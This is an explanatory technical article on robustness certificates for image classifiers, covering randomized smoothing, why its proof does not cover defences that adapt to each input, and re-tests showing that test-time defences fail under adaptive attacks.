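# Certifying defences that change with the test input

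## What a robustness certificate is, and what it assumes about the defence

A robustness certificate is a proof, made for one input at a time, that a classifier's prediction stays the same for every change to that input up to a stated size, called the certified radius. Researchers developed certificates in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a neural network misclassifies them. The most common certificates rely on random noise, and their proof assumes that the defence is one fixed procedure. Some defences instead pick a noise level, compute a mask, clean up the image or adjust the network's weights afresh for each input. The usual proof does not cover these input-adaptive defences as it stands, and whether it can be repaired depends on how the defence uses the input.

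The name "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which showed that an imperceptible but carefully chosen change to a test image can alter a network's prediction almost arbitrarily. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces the two standard examples: a panda that a network labels a gibbon after faint noise is added, and a stop sign with a few stickers on it that people still read easily but networks do not. The weakness persists after a decade of work on it, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates.

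### Limits on the attacker, and two kinds of evidence

No classifier can withstand an attacker who can change an image without limit, so every robustness claim applies only to changes within a stated limit. The two most common limits in the literature are L2 and L∞. The L2 limit bounds the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The L∞ limit bounds the largest change to any single pixel value but not the number of pixels changed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an L2 length of 1.0, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, allows a change of all 255 brightness steps in one pixel, 25 steps in each of 100 pixels, or 8 steps in each of 1,000 pixels.

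An L∞ limit of 8 steps, about 0.031, allows much larger changes, because the attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8 steps at once. If an image has $d$ pixel values, a change within an L∞ limit $r$ can have an L2 length of up to $\sqrt{d}\,r$. With the 8-step limit, this maximum is about 1.7 for the 32 × 32 colour images of CIFAR-10, a standard small benchmark where $d$ is 3,072, and about 12 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. An L2 certificate therefore protects less against an L∞ attacker as images grow, and some of the input-adaptive designs are meant to recover that protection.

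A full claim also says what the attacker knows. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) offers a model sentence: 90% accuracy under L∞ changes of at most 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access, meaning someone who can read the network's weights and compute its gradients. An attack designed with full knowledge of the defence it targets is an adaptive attack. (The word has nothing to do with input-adaptive defences.)

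Most defences are tested by experiment, in which their designers run known attacks and report the accuracy that remains. As Cohen and colleagues point out, such a test shows only that a specific attack found no way to change a given prediction. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that most papers proposing defences are quickly shown to be incorrect, and attributed much of this to the difficulty of evaluating security by attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) presented a tailored attack for each of thirteen defences, but noted that a bad evaluation does not make the underlying idea worthless.

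*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences that need little computation on images of web-shop pages given to AI agents. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against attackers who did not know the defence, but 8.3% when the attack took the compression into account. With added random noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1% in the same comparison. The test used only 60 pages, but the confidence intervals for the two kinds of attack do not overlap.

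A robustness certificate replaces the search for an attack with a proof that none exists within a given radius of the input. The method may fail to certify a robust prediction, but it must not certify a fragile one. A certificate is sound if it holds for the deployed classifier, with at most the stated failure probability. Nearly all the problems with certifying input-adaptive defences arise because the proof applies to a different classifier from the one deployed.

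### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing takes any classifier $f$, the base classifier, and builds a steadier one from it. To classify an image $x$, make many copies, add fresh Gaussian noise to every pixel value of each copy, run $f$ on all of them and return the most frequent label. In the limit of infinitely many copies this defines the smoothed classifier

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+z) = c\big), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

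where $\sigma$, the noise level, is the standard deviation of the noise. The construction puts no demands on the architecture or size of $f$, which is why it reached full-size ImageNet photographs when other certified defences could not. In 2025 Sun, Mao and Vechev, in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, still described it as the most widely used probabilistic method, for the same reason.

The certificate for one image takes these steps, with the settings that Cohen and colleagues used:

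1. Run $f$ on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Run $f$ on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From that count, compute a lower bound $p$ on the true probability of the candidate label, chosen so that the bound is wrong with probability at most $\alpha = 0.001$.
4. If $p$ exceeds one half, return the label with the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Otherwise abstain.

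The second batch has to be fresh because a label chosen for its high frequency in a sample tends to be more frequent there than its true probability. Step 3 usually uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a textbook bound for coin-flip probabilities. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on the bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. The formula in step 4 is the two-class form, which treats all other labels as a single label with probability at most $1-p$. Bounding the runner-up's probability $p_B$ separately gives a slightly larger radius, $\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$.

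The proof is short enough to sketch. Suppose $f$ gives label A to a share $p$ of the noisy copies of $x$, and suppose nothing else about $f$ is known. An attacker adds a change $e$, so the noisy copies now scatter around $x+e$. Among all classifiers consistent with what we know, the worst one for us turns out to be very simple: it cuts the space in two with a flat boundary at right angles to $e$ and puts A on the side the attacker is moving away from. (This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing, which identifies the best way to tell two distributions apart.) For that worst case, A's share at the attacked image is

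$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|e\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

and this stays above one half exactly as long as $\|e\|_2 < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Since the flat-boundary classifier is a possible $f$, no argument that uses only $p$ and $\sigma$ can give a larger radius. Cohen and colleagues call the bound tight for this reason.

If $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. An attack of length 0.4 can reduce the label's share from 90% to 68% at worst, so the label keeps its majority. At length 0.64 the worst case reaches 50%, and beyond that the proof gives no guarantee. These figures treat $p$ as known. If $p$ were instead estimated from 100,000 votes, with 90,000 for the label, the lower bound would be about 0.897 and the radius about 0.63. With 900 votes out of 1,000, the radius would be about 0.55.

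Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. In the best case, all $n$ copies get the same label. A label with true probability $p$ gets all $n$ votes with probability $p^n$, so a unanimous vote only rules out values of $p$ for which $p^n$ falls below $\alpha$. The lower bound on $p$ therefore cannot exceed $\alpha^{1/n}$. With $n = 100{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, this limit is 0.99993 and the radius is at most about $3.81\sigma$, even for a classifier that returns the same label for every image. A million samples would raise the maximum radius only to about $4.35\sigma$, and reaching $5\sigma$ would take about 24 million.

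The ceiling shows up in every plot of certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that a system classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. The curve declines gently as $r$ grows and then drops abruptly to zero. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, discuss these "waterfalls" as one reason to want a large $\sigma$. But more noise lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with $\sigma = 0.25$ got 67% of images right and certified 49% at radius 0.5, but it could never certify anything beyond 0.95. With $\sigma = 1.0$ they could certify 12% at radius 3.0, but plain accuracy fell to 44%. Sun and colleagues found that the noise level that gives the largest radius differs a great deal from image to image. Any single $\sigma$ therefore gives some images a smaller radius than they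 could have, which makes it tempting to choose $\sigma$ separately for each input.

Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, still put the typical requirement at tens of thousands of noisy passes per input. Prediction without certification is much faster, taking about 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 noisy copies. The certificate applies to $g$, which nobody can evaluate exactly, so a live system takes a finite vote and may abstain when the result is close. An attacker inside the certified radius can push the vote towards a tie and force abstentions, but cannot make the system return a different label, except with probability of about $\alpha$.

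### The premise of one fixed procedure

Cohen and colleagues let $f$ be any function, even a random one. The condition that matters for input-adaptive defences is that the noise level "does not change with the input x". $f$ must not change with the input either. Cohen and colleagues did not need to state this because they had in mind static defences, whose parameters and procedure are fixed before the test input arrives.

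*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) states that smoothing controls the probability of a fixed output event as the centre of the noise moves. The event is the set of noisy images to which $f$ gives label A, and only the centre may differ between the original $x$ and the attacked $x+e$. An input-adaptive defence runs a procedure $f_x$ with noise $\sigma_x$ on the original and a possibly different procedure $f_{x+e}$ with noise $\sigma_{x+e}$ on the attacked version. The 100,000 votes counted at $x$ are votes of $f_x$, and the theorem correctly uses them to certify what $f_x$ would return at $x+e$. But the deployed system runs $f_{x+e}$ there, and the votes carry no information about $f_{x+e}$, so the certificate does not cover the deployed system.

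The premise can fail even when nothing is visibly tuned to the input. A system that discards noisy copies on which the network is unsure, then counts votes among the rest, looks static because it applies the same discarding rule to every image. Yet if it discards nine copies in ten and one label gets 90% of the remaining votes, the probability that a copy is both kept and given that label is only 0.09, and the share of copies kept changes as the centre moves. Khilji and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with $\sigma = 1$ and a filter that keeps only values outside the interval from −1 to 1, labelling them by side. At −0.1, the left label has 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the standard formula yields a radius of 0.19, but the label flips at 0, only 0.1 away. They also verified label changes inside radii computed this way for AuditVotes, a released system with a confidence filter.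 Counting discarded copies in the denominator allows a valid certificate for the same filtered classifier, and gives a radius of exactly 0.1 in the one-dimensional example.

Processing after the noise is added does not invalidate the certificate, as long as the same function is applied for every input. Denoised smoothing, for instance, adds noise to the image, removes it with a pretrained denoiser and then classifies the result. The denoiser's output varies with the noisy copy, but the denoiser never receives $x$ itself, so it and the classifier can together be treated as $f$. The practical check for any defence is whether any of its computation uses the raw input without added noise.

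### Where the input gets in

The best-studied case is a noise level that changes with the input. A defence might use little noise on images near a decision boundary, where noise does damage, and more on images far from one. The clouds of noisy copies around $x$ and $x+e$ then have different widths, so the flat boundary is no longer the worst case. Súkeník and colleagues showed that several published certificates of this kind lacked valid proofs.

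A defence can also work out which parts of the image matter and mask the rest, which leaves an L∞ attacker fewer pixels to use. But if the mask is computed from the raw image, a small change to the image can switch whole regions on or off, so the classifier's inputs before and after the change can differ by far more than $e$. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) instead computes the mask from a noisy copy and accounts for this extra use of the image in the certificate. Masks don't always help, even when no certificate is required. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, the robustness on web-shop pages came from a global noise level, and masks or noise levels estimated from each page added nothing.

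Purification alters the input itself, trying to remove an attack before classification. Many purifiers use diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove noise in stages. *TARO* (2026), a current example, runs an optimisation on each test image and uses the stages of a diffusion model as denoisers for coarse and fine detail. The standard proof holds if the defence purifies each noisy copy, because the purifier is then part of $f$, but the purifier must run 100,000 times per image, which takes more than a day at one second per run. If the defence instead purifies first and adds noise afterwards, an attack $e$ moves the centre of the noise from the purified $x$ to the purified $x+e$. A certificate then needs a proven bound on the distance between those two points, and small differences can grow at every step of a long optimisation through a neural network.

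Finally, a defence can change the model, for example by taking a few gradient steps on the network's weights for each test input. Then $f$ differs between $x$ and $x+e$ in a way that is hard to describe, let alone bound. Defences that optimise the input or the model at test time have so far been supported by experiments, whose results have not held up well. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested a range of these defences and found none that significantly improved on static defences.

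Several methods vary the number of noisy copies from input to input, but they leave the smoothed classifier $g$ unchanged and vary only the sampling used to estimate its top probability. They are therefore not defences that change with the input, although names such as "input-specific" can suggest otherwise. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a small pilot batch to choose how many more copies of each image to sample. The method aims to reduce no image's certified radius by more than 0.05, and on ImageNet it cut certification time from 962 to 250 minutes. *RRISE* (2026) also lists such methods separately from those that adapt the noise.

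A Clopper–Pearson bound is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, so the guarantee fails if one looks at the votes, draws more and applies the formula again. Chen and colleagues' published algorithm reuses the pilot votes in the final bound, which the formula does not strictly cover. The effect is probably small, and a fresh batch would remove it. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) solves the problem with confidence sequences, which give a bound after every sample such that all the bounds hold at once with probability at least $1-\alpha$. One can then stop sampling at any point, for example after ten copies if certification already looks hopeless.

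### Noise that hides the attack

The first certificates from smoothing came from differential privacy, a theory of how to publish results computed from a database without exposing any one person in it. The method adds enough random noise that every possible result is almost as likely with a given record as without it. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records, so the noise has to hide the attacker's change to the image.

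If the noise hides every change to an image up to some size, no change within that size can shift the vote far, so a label with a large enough lead stays ahead. Suppose instead that "panda" won 90% of the votes on noisy copies of $x$ but only 10% on noisy copies of $x+e$. Anyone told a single vote could then guess, with good odds, which of the two images it came from, so the noise would not have hidden the change.

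Lecuyer and colleagues used their system, PixelDP, to train the first certified classifier for ImageNet. They could add the noise to the input or after an early layer of the network, scaled to how much the layers before it can magnify a change. They required the rest of the network to work only on the noised values, with no connection that carries the image past the noise. This requirement is a specific form of the fixed-procedure premise that a designer can check. It preserves the privacy guarantee because any computation on already noised values is post-processing, which cannot weaken such a guarantee.

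The radii were valid but much smaller than they needed to be. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences* (2026) describes how later work first tightened the bound using Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and how Cohen and colleagues then derived the optimal bound from hypothesis testing. Cohen and colleagues' analysis no longer involved differential privacy, so they dropped the PixelDP name. They also lost the use of differential privacy's theorems about repeated noisy measurements of the same data, in which each measurement may depend on the results of earlier ones. The hypothesis-testing proof deals with a single draw of noise around $x$. Lyu and colleagues later recovered exactly the same radius from a newer formulation of differential privacy, which made those theorems usable again.

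## Nine defences that optimise at test time, re-tested with stronger attacks

Eight defences that optimise at test time, published between 2020 and 2022, had reported accuracies of 51% to 79% on attacked CIFAR-10 images under an L∞ limit of 8/255. A ninth had a reported accuracy of 50% under a limit of 2/255. Croce and colleagues re-tested all nine with attacks chosen to suit each defence, and accuracy fell by more than half for four of them.

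Adapting at test time is a reasonable idea because the defence can respond to each image, whereas a static network must be prepared in advance for every attack. Similar methods had already helped networks cope with natural damage to images. Croce and colleagues sort the designs into input purification and model adaptation, which includes changes to a network's internal activations as well as its weights.

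### How the defences work

The simplest of the purifiers is the anti-adversary of Alfarra and colleagues (2022). After the network classifies an image, the defence takes two gradient steps that change the pixels to raise the network's confidence in that label. The network then classifies the changed image. Attacks usually lower confidence in the correct label, and Alfarra and colleagues intended the two steps to cancel this effect. But if the attack has already changed the label, the steps reinforce the wrong one. Croce and colleagues point out that the defence therefore has the same decision boundary as the network, apart from rare numerical effects, so it cannot make the network fundamentally more robust.

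Mao and colleagues (2021) use a signal that does not depend on the label. They train a small auxiliary network on the classifier's internal activations to give similar outputs for randomly transformed versions of one image and different outputs for different images. They assume that an attack disturbs this pattern when it changes the predicted label, so at test time the defence takes 40 gradient steps on the pixels to restore the pattern. In the released code, the comparison images come from the same test batch, so the result for one image depends on the others.

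Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) purify images with a score network, which estimates the direction in which a noisy image becomes more like a natural one. The defence adds Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ to the image and takes ten steps in the estimated direction. It repeats this ten times with fresh noise and averages the classifier's outputs. The method is closely related to the diffusion purifiers. Every step uses only the noised copy, so the standard smoothing certificate would apply to a version that took a majority vote over many copies. But at this noise level, the largest L2 radius that 100,000 copies can certify is about 0.95, which is too small to cover an L∞ limit of 8/255.

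Kang and colleagues (2021) defend the network by adding a layer to it. The usual layers turn the image into a list of features $z(0)$, and the extra layer solves the differential equation $dz/dt = h(z)$ from that starting point up to time 5. Kang and colleagues train $h$ so that the equation has stable equilibrium points. Slightly different starting points should then drift towards the same place, so the effect of a small attack should die away. The design has no separate optimiser, but Croce and colleagues count it as model adaptation because an iterative numerical solver computes the layer's output.

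The other five defences use related ideas:

- Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2020) adjust the pixels until two transformed versions of the image receive matching predictions. They do this under eleven different limits on the adjustment and keep the best result.
- Wu and colleagues (2021) raise the classifier's loss for all classes at once, on the theory that a wrong label gives way more easily than a right one.
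- Hwang, Lee and Rhee (2021) train a second network to recognise attacked images, and alter each test image until that network rates it as clean.
- Qian and colleagues (2021) do much the same in a single gradient step.
- Chen, Li and Zhang (2021) add corrections to the activations in each layer, pulling them towards a simpler set of patterns learned from training images.

### What the stronger attacks left

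Croce and colleagues tested the defences on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8/255, except for Chen, Li and Zhang's defence, which they tested at 2/255 because its strongest claim was for that limit. The attacker has white-box access, including to any auxiliary networks, but does not know the random numbers that the defence will draw. Croce and colleagues measured robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that still get the correct label, both for each defence and for its static model, the same network without the test-time step. The re-tested figures are upper limits on the true robust accuracy, since a stronger attack may exist.

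| Defence | Reported | Re-tested | Static model | Inference cost (static model = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfarra and colleagues | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 |
| Wu and colleagues | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46 |
| Mao and colleagues | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 |
| Kang and colleagues | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 |
| Hwang, Lee and Rhee | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40 |
| Yoon, Hwang and Lee | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 |
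| Qian and colleagues | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4 |
| Shi, Holtz and Mishne | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 |
| Chen, Li and Zhang (limit 2/255) | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59 |

The 34.5% in the last row comes from Croce and colleagues' rerun of the original test, which had given 50%. Croce and colleagues tested Mao and colleagues' defence with batches of 50 images instead of 512 so that the test would fit on one graphics card. The smaller batches may have weakened the defence, but attacks made for the static model still gave an accuracy of 63.9%, close to the 63.83% in the original paper.

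The first five defences in the table were added to networks that adversarial training (training on attacked images) had already made robust. None of the five improved robustness further. Croce and colleagues conclude that four of them weaken the network, but most of the tests used 1,000 images, so one percentage point is ten images. Losses of one or two points are weak evidence of harm, though they contradict the gains that the defences' designers had reported. Hwang, Lee and Rhee's defence lost 5.5 points, which is clearer evidence. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the same defence did raise robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%, but a longer attack cut the figure to 25.0%, and the static network was weak to begin with, since ordinary adversarial training gives more than 40% on that dataset.

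The anti-adversary defence hid the model's gradients but left its decisions unchanged. RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label and therefore needs no gradients, brought accuracy to 66.6% with 10,000 queries per image, both with and without the defence.

In the last four rows, almost all the protection has to come from the test-time step. Yoon, Hwang and Lee's purifier raised a network's robustness from zero to 33.7%, the largest real gain in the study. That is about half the robustness that the best static network in the table has by itself, and the purifier takes 176 times the computation.

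### Why the first tests missed this

Most of the designers had tested their defences with transfer attacks, which are made against the static network and replayed on the defended one, so they take no account of the defence. Chen, Li and Zhang argued that an attack tailored to their defence was infeasible, partly because the gradient through their optimiser was too hard to compute. Croce and colleagues avoided computing it by letting the optimiser run, holding its corrections fixed and taking the gradient of the final pass through the network. With this approximate gradient, the standard attack PGD (projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the classifier's error) reduced accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%. A stronger variant, AutoPGD, reduced it to 5.6%.

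Some of the transfer tests also contained a mistake. AutoAttack, a widely used suite of attacks, returns the original image by default if the network already misclassifies it or if the attack fails. The attack fails on most images when the static network is robust, so Kang and colleagues mostly transferred unaltered images to their defended network. Croce and colleagues instead transferred the altered images with the highest loss, whether or not they had fooled the static network. The defended network's accuracy was 60.9% on AutoAttack's output and 52.2% on the highest-loss images. The same default explains why Mao and colleagues measured higher accuracy against AutoAttack (67.79%) than against a simpler attack (63.83%).

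Even an attacker who targets the full defence may not get a useful gradient, because gradients may vanish or explode over many optimisation steps, and some steps have no useful gradient at all. The usual workaround is BPDA (Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation), which runs the real defence forwards but computes the gradient as if the difficult part were something simpler, often as if it changed nothing. The approximation gets worse as the optimisation gets longer. Against Shi, Holtz and Mishne's purifier, Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images, so that the attack pushed every stage of the purification towards a wrong label, and accuracy fell to 3.7%. Yoon, Hwang and Lee had used BPDA in their own evaluation, although their purifier is differentiable from end to end and the exact gradient was therefore available.

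Randomised defences are also harder to test because an attack tuned to one draw of noise may fail on the next. The attacker therefore averages the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Croce and colleagues averaged over 200 draws at each attack step against Yoon, Hwang and Lee's defence. This makes attacks on slow defences even slower. Mao and colleagues' purifier takes 407 times as long as a plain prediction, so an attack step that averages over 16 draws takes as long as about 6,500 plain predictions. Evaluators with a normal computing budget will be tempted to stop the attack early, which makes a slow defence look strong.

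Several of the original papers contained warning signs. A one-step attack beat a many-step attack on Shi, Holtz and Mishne's defence. Mao and colleagues and Hwang, Lee and Rhee tailored attacks to their own defences, but these did no better than attacks that ignored the defence. Croce and colleagues recommend checking for such results, and give a sequence of tests to run, from transfer and label-only attacks to gradient attacks on the whole pipeline. They could not offer a standard protocol, because the most effective attack differed between defences. This is the practical argument for a proof, since without one a new defence can be relied on only until someone finds an attack that works against it.

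Croce and colleagues call their results disappointing but still expect that defences using test-time optimisation could bring significant gains. They suggest that the extra computation might become a strength if it increased the attacker's computation even more than the defender's.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Much of the newer work defends CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the closest match. Adversarial training takes a lot of compute for a model of this size and reduces its accuracy on ordinary images, so a defence that needs no training is attractive. Undefended CLIP also has almost no robustness, so large improvements are easy to report.

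The usual test is again a transfer attack, which *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes as making the attacks against plain CLIP and then feeding them to the defended system. The justification is that real attackers can download the public model but do not know what defence has been added. The best-known defence tested this way is the test-time counterattack of *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), which runs PGD on the incoming image to push its features away from where the attacker left them. Both that paper and *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), which extends the method, acknowledge that tailored attacks can circumvent test-time defences.

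Two of the nine defences are still used as baselines. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) lists robust accuracies on ImageNet of 10.1% for Wu and colleagues' defence and 37.1% for the anti-adversary, compared with 0.6% for plain CLIP. The anti-adversary only reinforces the model's own label, so its gain of 36.5 points is hard to explain unless the attack or the implementation differs from those that Croce and colleagues used.

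*ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) sets the noise level for each image to $\sigma(x) = 0.03 + 0.042\,r(x)$, where $r(x)$ is the relative increase in how far the image's features move under strong noise compared with weak noise. The defence averages the features of noisy copies made at that level and moves the original features towards the average and beyond it. It does so only if $r(x)$ plus a second score, for how unstable the prediction is, reaches a threshold. The attacks in the paper's main threat model do not take the defence into account, and accuracy stays near 60% as the L∞ limit grows from 1/255 to 16/255. This flat curve is not reassuring, because an attack on plain CLIP changes the image as much as the limit allows, so a larger limit leaves a stronger trace for the noise test to detect. An attacker who knew the formula could look for a change that makes CLIP misclassify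 the image but keeps the sum under the threshold, and the defence would then apply no correction.

*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) reports stranger results. The method flips and rotates the image, checks whether the features all shift in the same direction, and if so moves them a long way in the opposite direction. Over thirteen datasets, its accuracy averages 80.9% under PGD at 4/255 and about 60% on clean images. It classifies attacked images better than clean ones on all thirteen. On Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken, its accuracy is 65.6% on attacked images and 16.5% on clean ones.

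An attacker can leave the image unchanged, so true robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. When measured robust accuracy does exceed it, the reason is probably that PGD uses the correct label to decide which way to push the image, so any method that reverses the push can recover the label. Su and Balogh acknowledge that their method exploits a flaw in untargeted attacks, which push away from the correct label without aiming at a particular wrong one. They report that it still outperforms other test-time defences against attacks that avoid the flaw, but claim only "nontrivial" robustness to adaptive attacks.

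Kim and Um (2026), in *SS-TPT*, tested their defence against an attacker who knows it. The defence is a form of prompt tuning, which adapts the text that CLIP compares with the image. For each test image, it makes 15 altered views and scores each one by how stable its prediction is and how close its features are to those of the other views. It then takes one gradient step on the numbers that encode the prompt, and returns a weighted average of the predictions for all the views. Under PGD at 1/255, it labels 81.0% of images correctly on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, and 34.6% on DTD, a dataset of textures. Accuracy on Caltech101 is between 75% and 81% under three other standard attacks, AutoAttack, CW and DI²-FGSM. When the attack runs through the whole pipeline, with BPDA and ten EOT draws per step, accuracy falls to 69.3% on Caltech101 and 22.1% on DTD.

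Knowledge of the defence thus matters more than the choice of standard attack. The 69.3% is more credible than most figures in this literature, but it was measured at a limit eight times smaller than in the 2022 study, with an attack of only seven steps. Kim and Um also list results for rival defences under this attack. The test-time counterattack scores 54.5%, compared with 47.4% under ordinary PGD, which would be odd if the attack were tailored to it. Kim and Um describe an attack on SS-TPT's own prediction, so they probably replayed that attack on the rivals, and the figures do not show which defence is strongest.

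Plain CLIP is also an easy baseline to beat. In Kim and Um's comparison with defences that act during training, the best adversarially trained version of CLIP averages 46.4% robust accuracy over eight datasets, and SS-TPT with 63 views averages 45.8%. SS-TPT is more accurate on clean images, at 53.0% against 46.5%. It takes 0.74 seconds per image, far less than most of the earlier defences, while CLIP alone takes 0.43.

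The sharpest recent drop comes from SAFER, a defence that adapts the model. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) builds on methods that keep updating a network's weights on the stream of test images, so one attacked image can damage the predictions for later ones too. SAFER makes four randomly altered versions of each image, discards whichever of the five views (the original included) agrees least with the rest, and uses a weighted average of the others for both the prediction and the weight update. In the main tests, the attacker trains a separate surrogate network, attacks images against it with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, and inserts them into the stream. On a set of paintings, with every image attacked, accuracy is 5% for Tent, a standard adaptation method, and 73% with SAFER added. SAFER's accuracy is the same when AutoAttack replaces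 PGD on the surrogate.

Koziak and Guo then attacked SAFER with EOT, taking gradients through its random alterations. With one draw per step, accuracy fell to between 13% and 18% for the three variants they tested. With eight draws, it fell to between 6% and 7%, compared with 1% to 2% for Tent alone. Koziak and Guo attribute the weakness to the random alterations because the variants had almost the same accuracy with eight draws, although they combine the views differently.

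Koziak and Guo argue that the transfer setting is the realistic one because an outside attacker cannot read a deployed system's weights or control the order of its inputs. This is a fair description of some attackers, but one who can query the system needs neither its weights nor knowledge of its defence, as RayS showed on the anti-adversary. Koziak and Guo leave attacks that also differentiate through the weight updates to future work, and call a fully defence-aware attacker an open challenge for defences of this type.

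## Choosing the noise level separately for each input

A defence can adapt to each input by changing only the noise level $\sigma$, which is a much smaller intervention than optimising the image or the network's weights. The smoothing formula returns a radius for any $\sigma$, and *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) proposed choosing the $\sigma$ that makes this radius as large as possible. (This work is separate from the anti-adversary of Alfarra and colleagues.) The radii grew, but the standard proof does not cover them, and the fix that Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues added makes the system depend on everything it has classified before.

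### Raising the radius by gradient ascent

Raising $\sigma$ increases the radius directly but usually shrinks the label's lead, so the best level differs between images. Alfarra and colleagues show one image for which lowering $\sigma$ from a fixed level of 0.5 to 0.368 gives a larger radius, and another for which raising it from 0.25 to 0.423 is better.

The method starts from the $\sigma$ used in training and adjusts it in small steps to increase a radius $R(\sigma)$. At each step it draws standard Gaussian noise $\hat\epsilon$, runs the network on $x + \sigma\hat\epsilon$, computes $R(\sigma)$ and moves $\sigma$ along the gradient. The radius comes from the standard formula with a separate term for the runner-up, but it uses the network's average probabilities for the top two labels instead of bounds from a vote. A vote would have no useful gradient because it jumps from one label to another.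 Writing the noise as $\sigma\hat\epsilon$ makes $\sigma$ part of the network's input, so the gradient can be computed in the usual way.

Once the ascent stops, ordinary certification runs with the chosen $\sigma$. The ascent adds little time. With 900 steps, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 1.8 seconds, compared with 1.6 without the ascent. With 400 steps, an ImageNet image took 136 seconds, compared with 109.5.

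Súkeník and colleagues criticise the search itself. Most of the experiments use a single noisy copy per step, which makes the gradient very erratic. The code also caps the probabilities at 0.98, so it raises $\sigma$ whenever the leading label's probability is above that. More fundamentally, $R(\sigma)$ often has no maximum. If one label covers nearly all of the space far from the image, its share of the noisy copies approaches 1 as $\sigma$ grows, and the radius grows without limit. The final $\sigma$ then depends on the number of steps. That label may be wrong, because the search has no access to the correct label. Alfarra and colleagues define their objective for the label that leads at the starting $\sigma$, but their published algorithm uses whichever label leads at each step.

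These faults can produce a poor $\sigma$, but the radius is still correct for a static classifier that uses that $\sigma$ everywhere. The radius does not apply to the deployed system, which runs the ascent again on the attacked image.

### A false certificate on a line

A one-dimensional example shows the damage. Suppose the inputs are numbers, and the base classifier returns B for inputs between 0.7 and 1.3 and A for all others.

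| Input | σ | Share of A | Share of B | Label | Computed radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.855 | 0.145 | A | 1.057 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.997 | B | 0.278 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.764 | 0.236 | A | 0.720 |

A system that uses $\sigma = 1$ at the input 0 computes a radius of 1.057 there, which covers the input 1. If it uses $\sigma = 0.1$ at 1, it returns B, so the certificate is false. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee applies only if the system also uses $\sigma = 1$ at the input 1. In that case, the theorem guarantees A at least 52.3% of the votes, and A's true share is 76.4%.

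Maximising the computed radius makes the two noise levels diverge in this way. Both inputs start at $\sigma = 0.25$. At 0, the label is A, and the radius rises from 0.700 to 1.057 as $\sigma$ rises to 1. At 1, the label is B, and the radius rises from 0.185 to 0.278 as $\sigma$ falls to 0.1. Together, these changes make one of the two certificates false.

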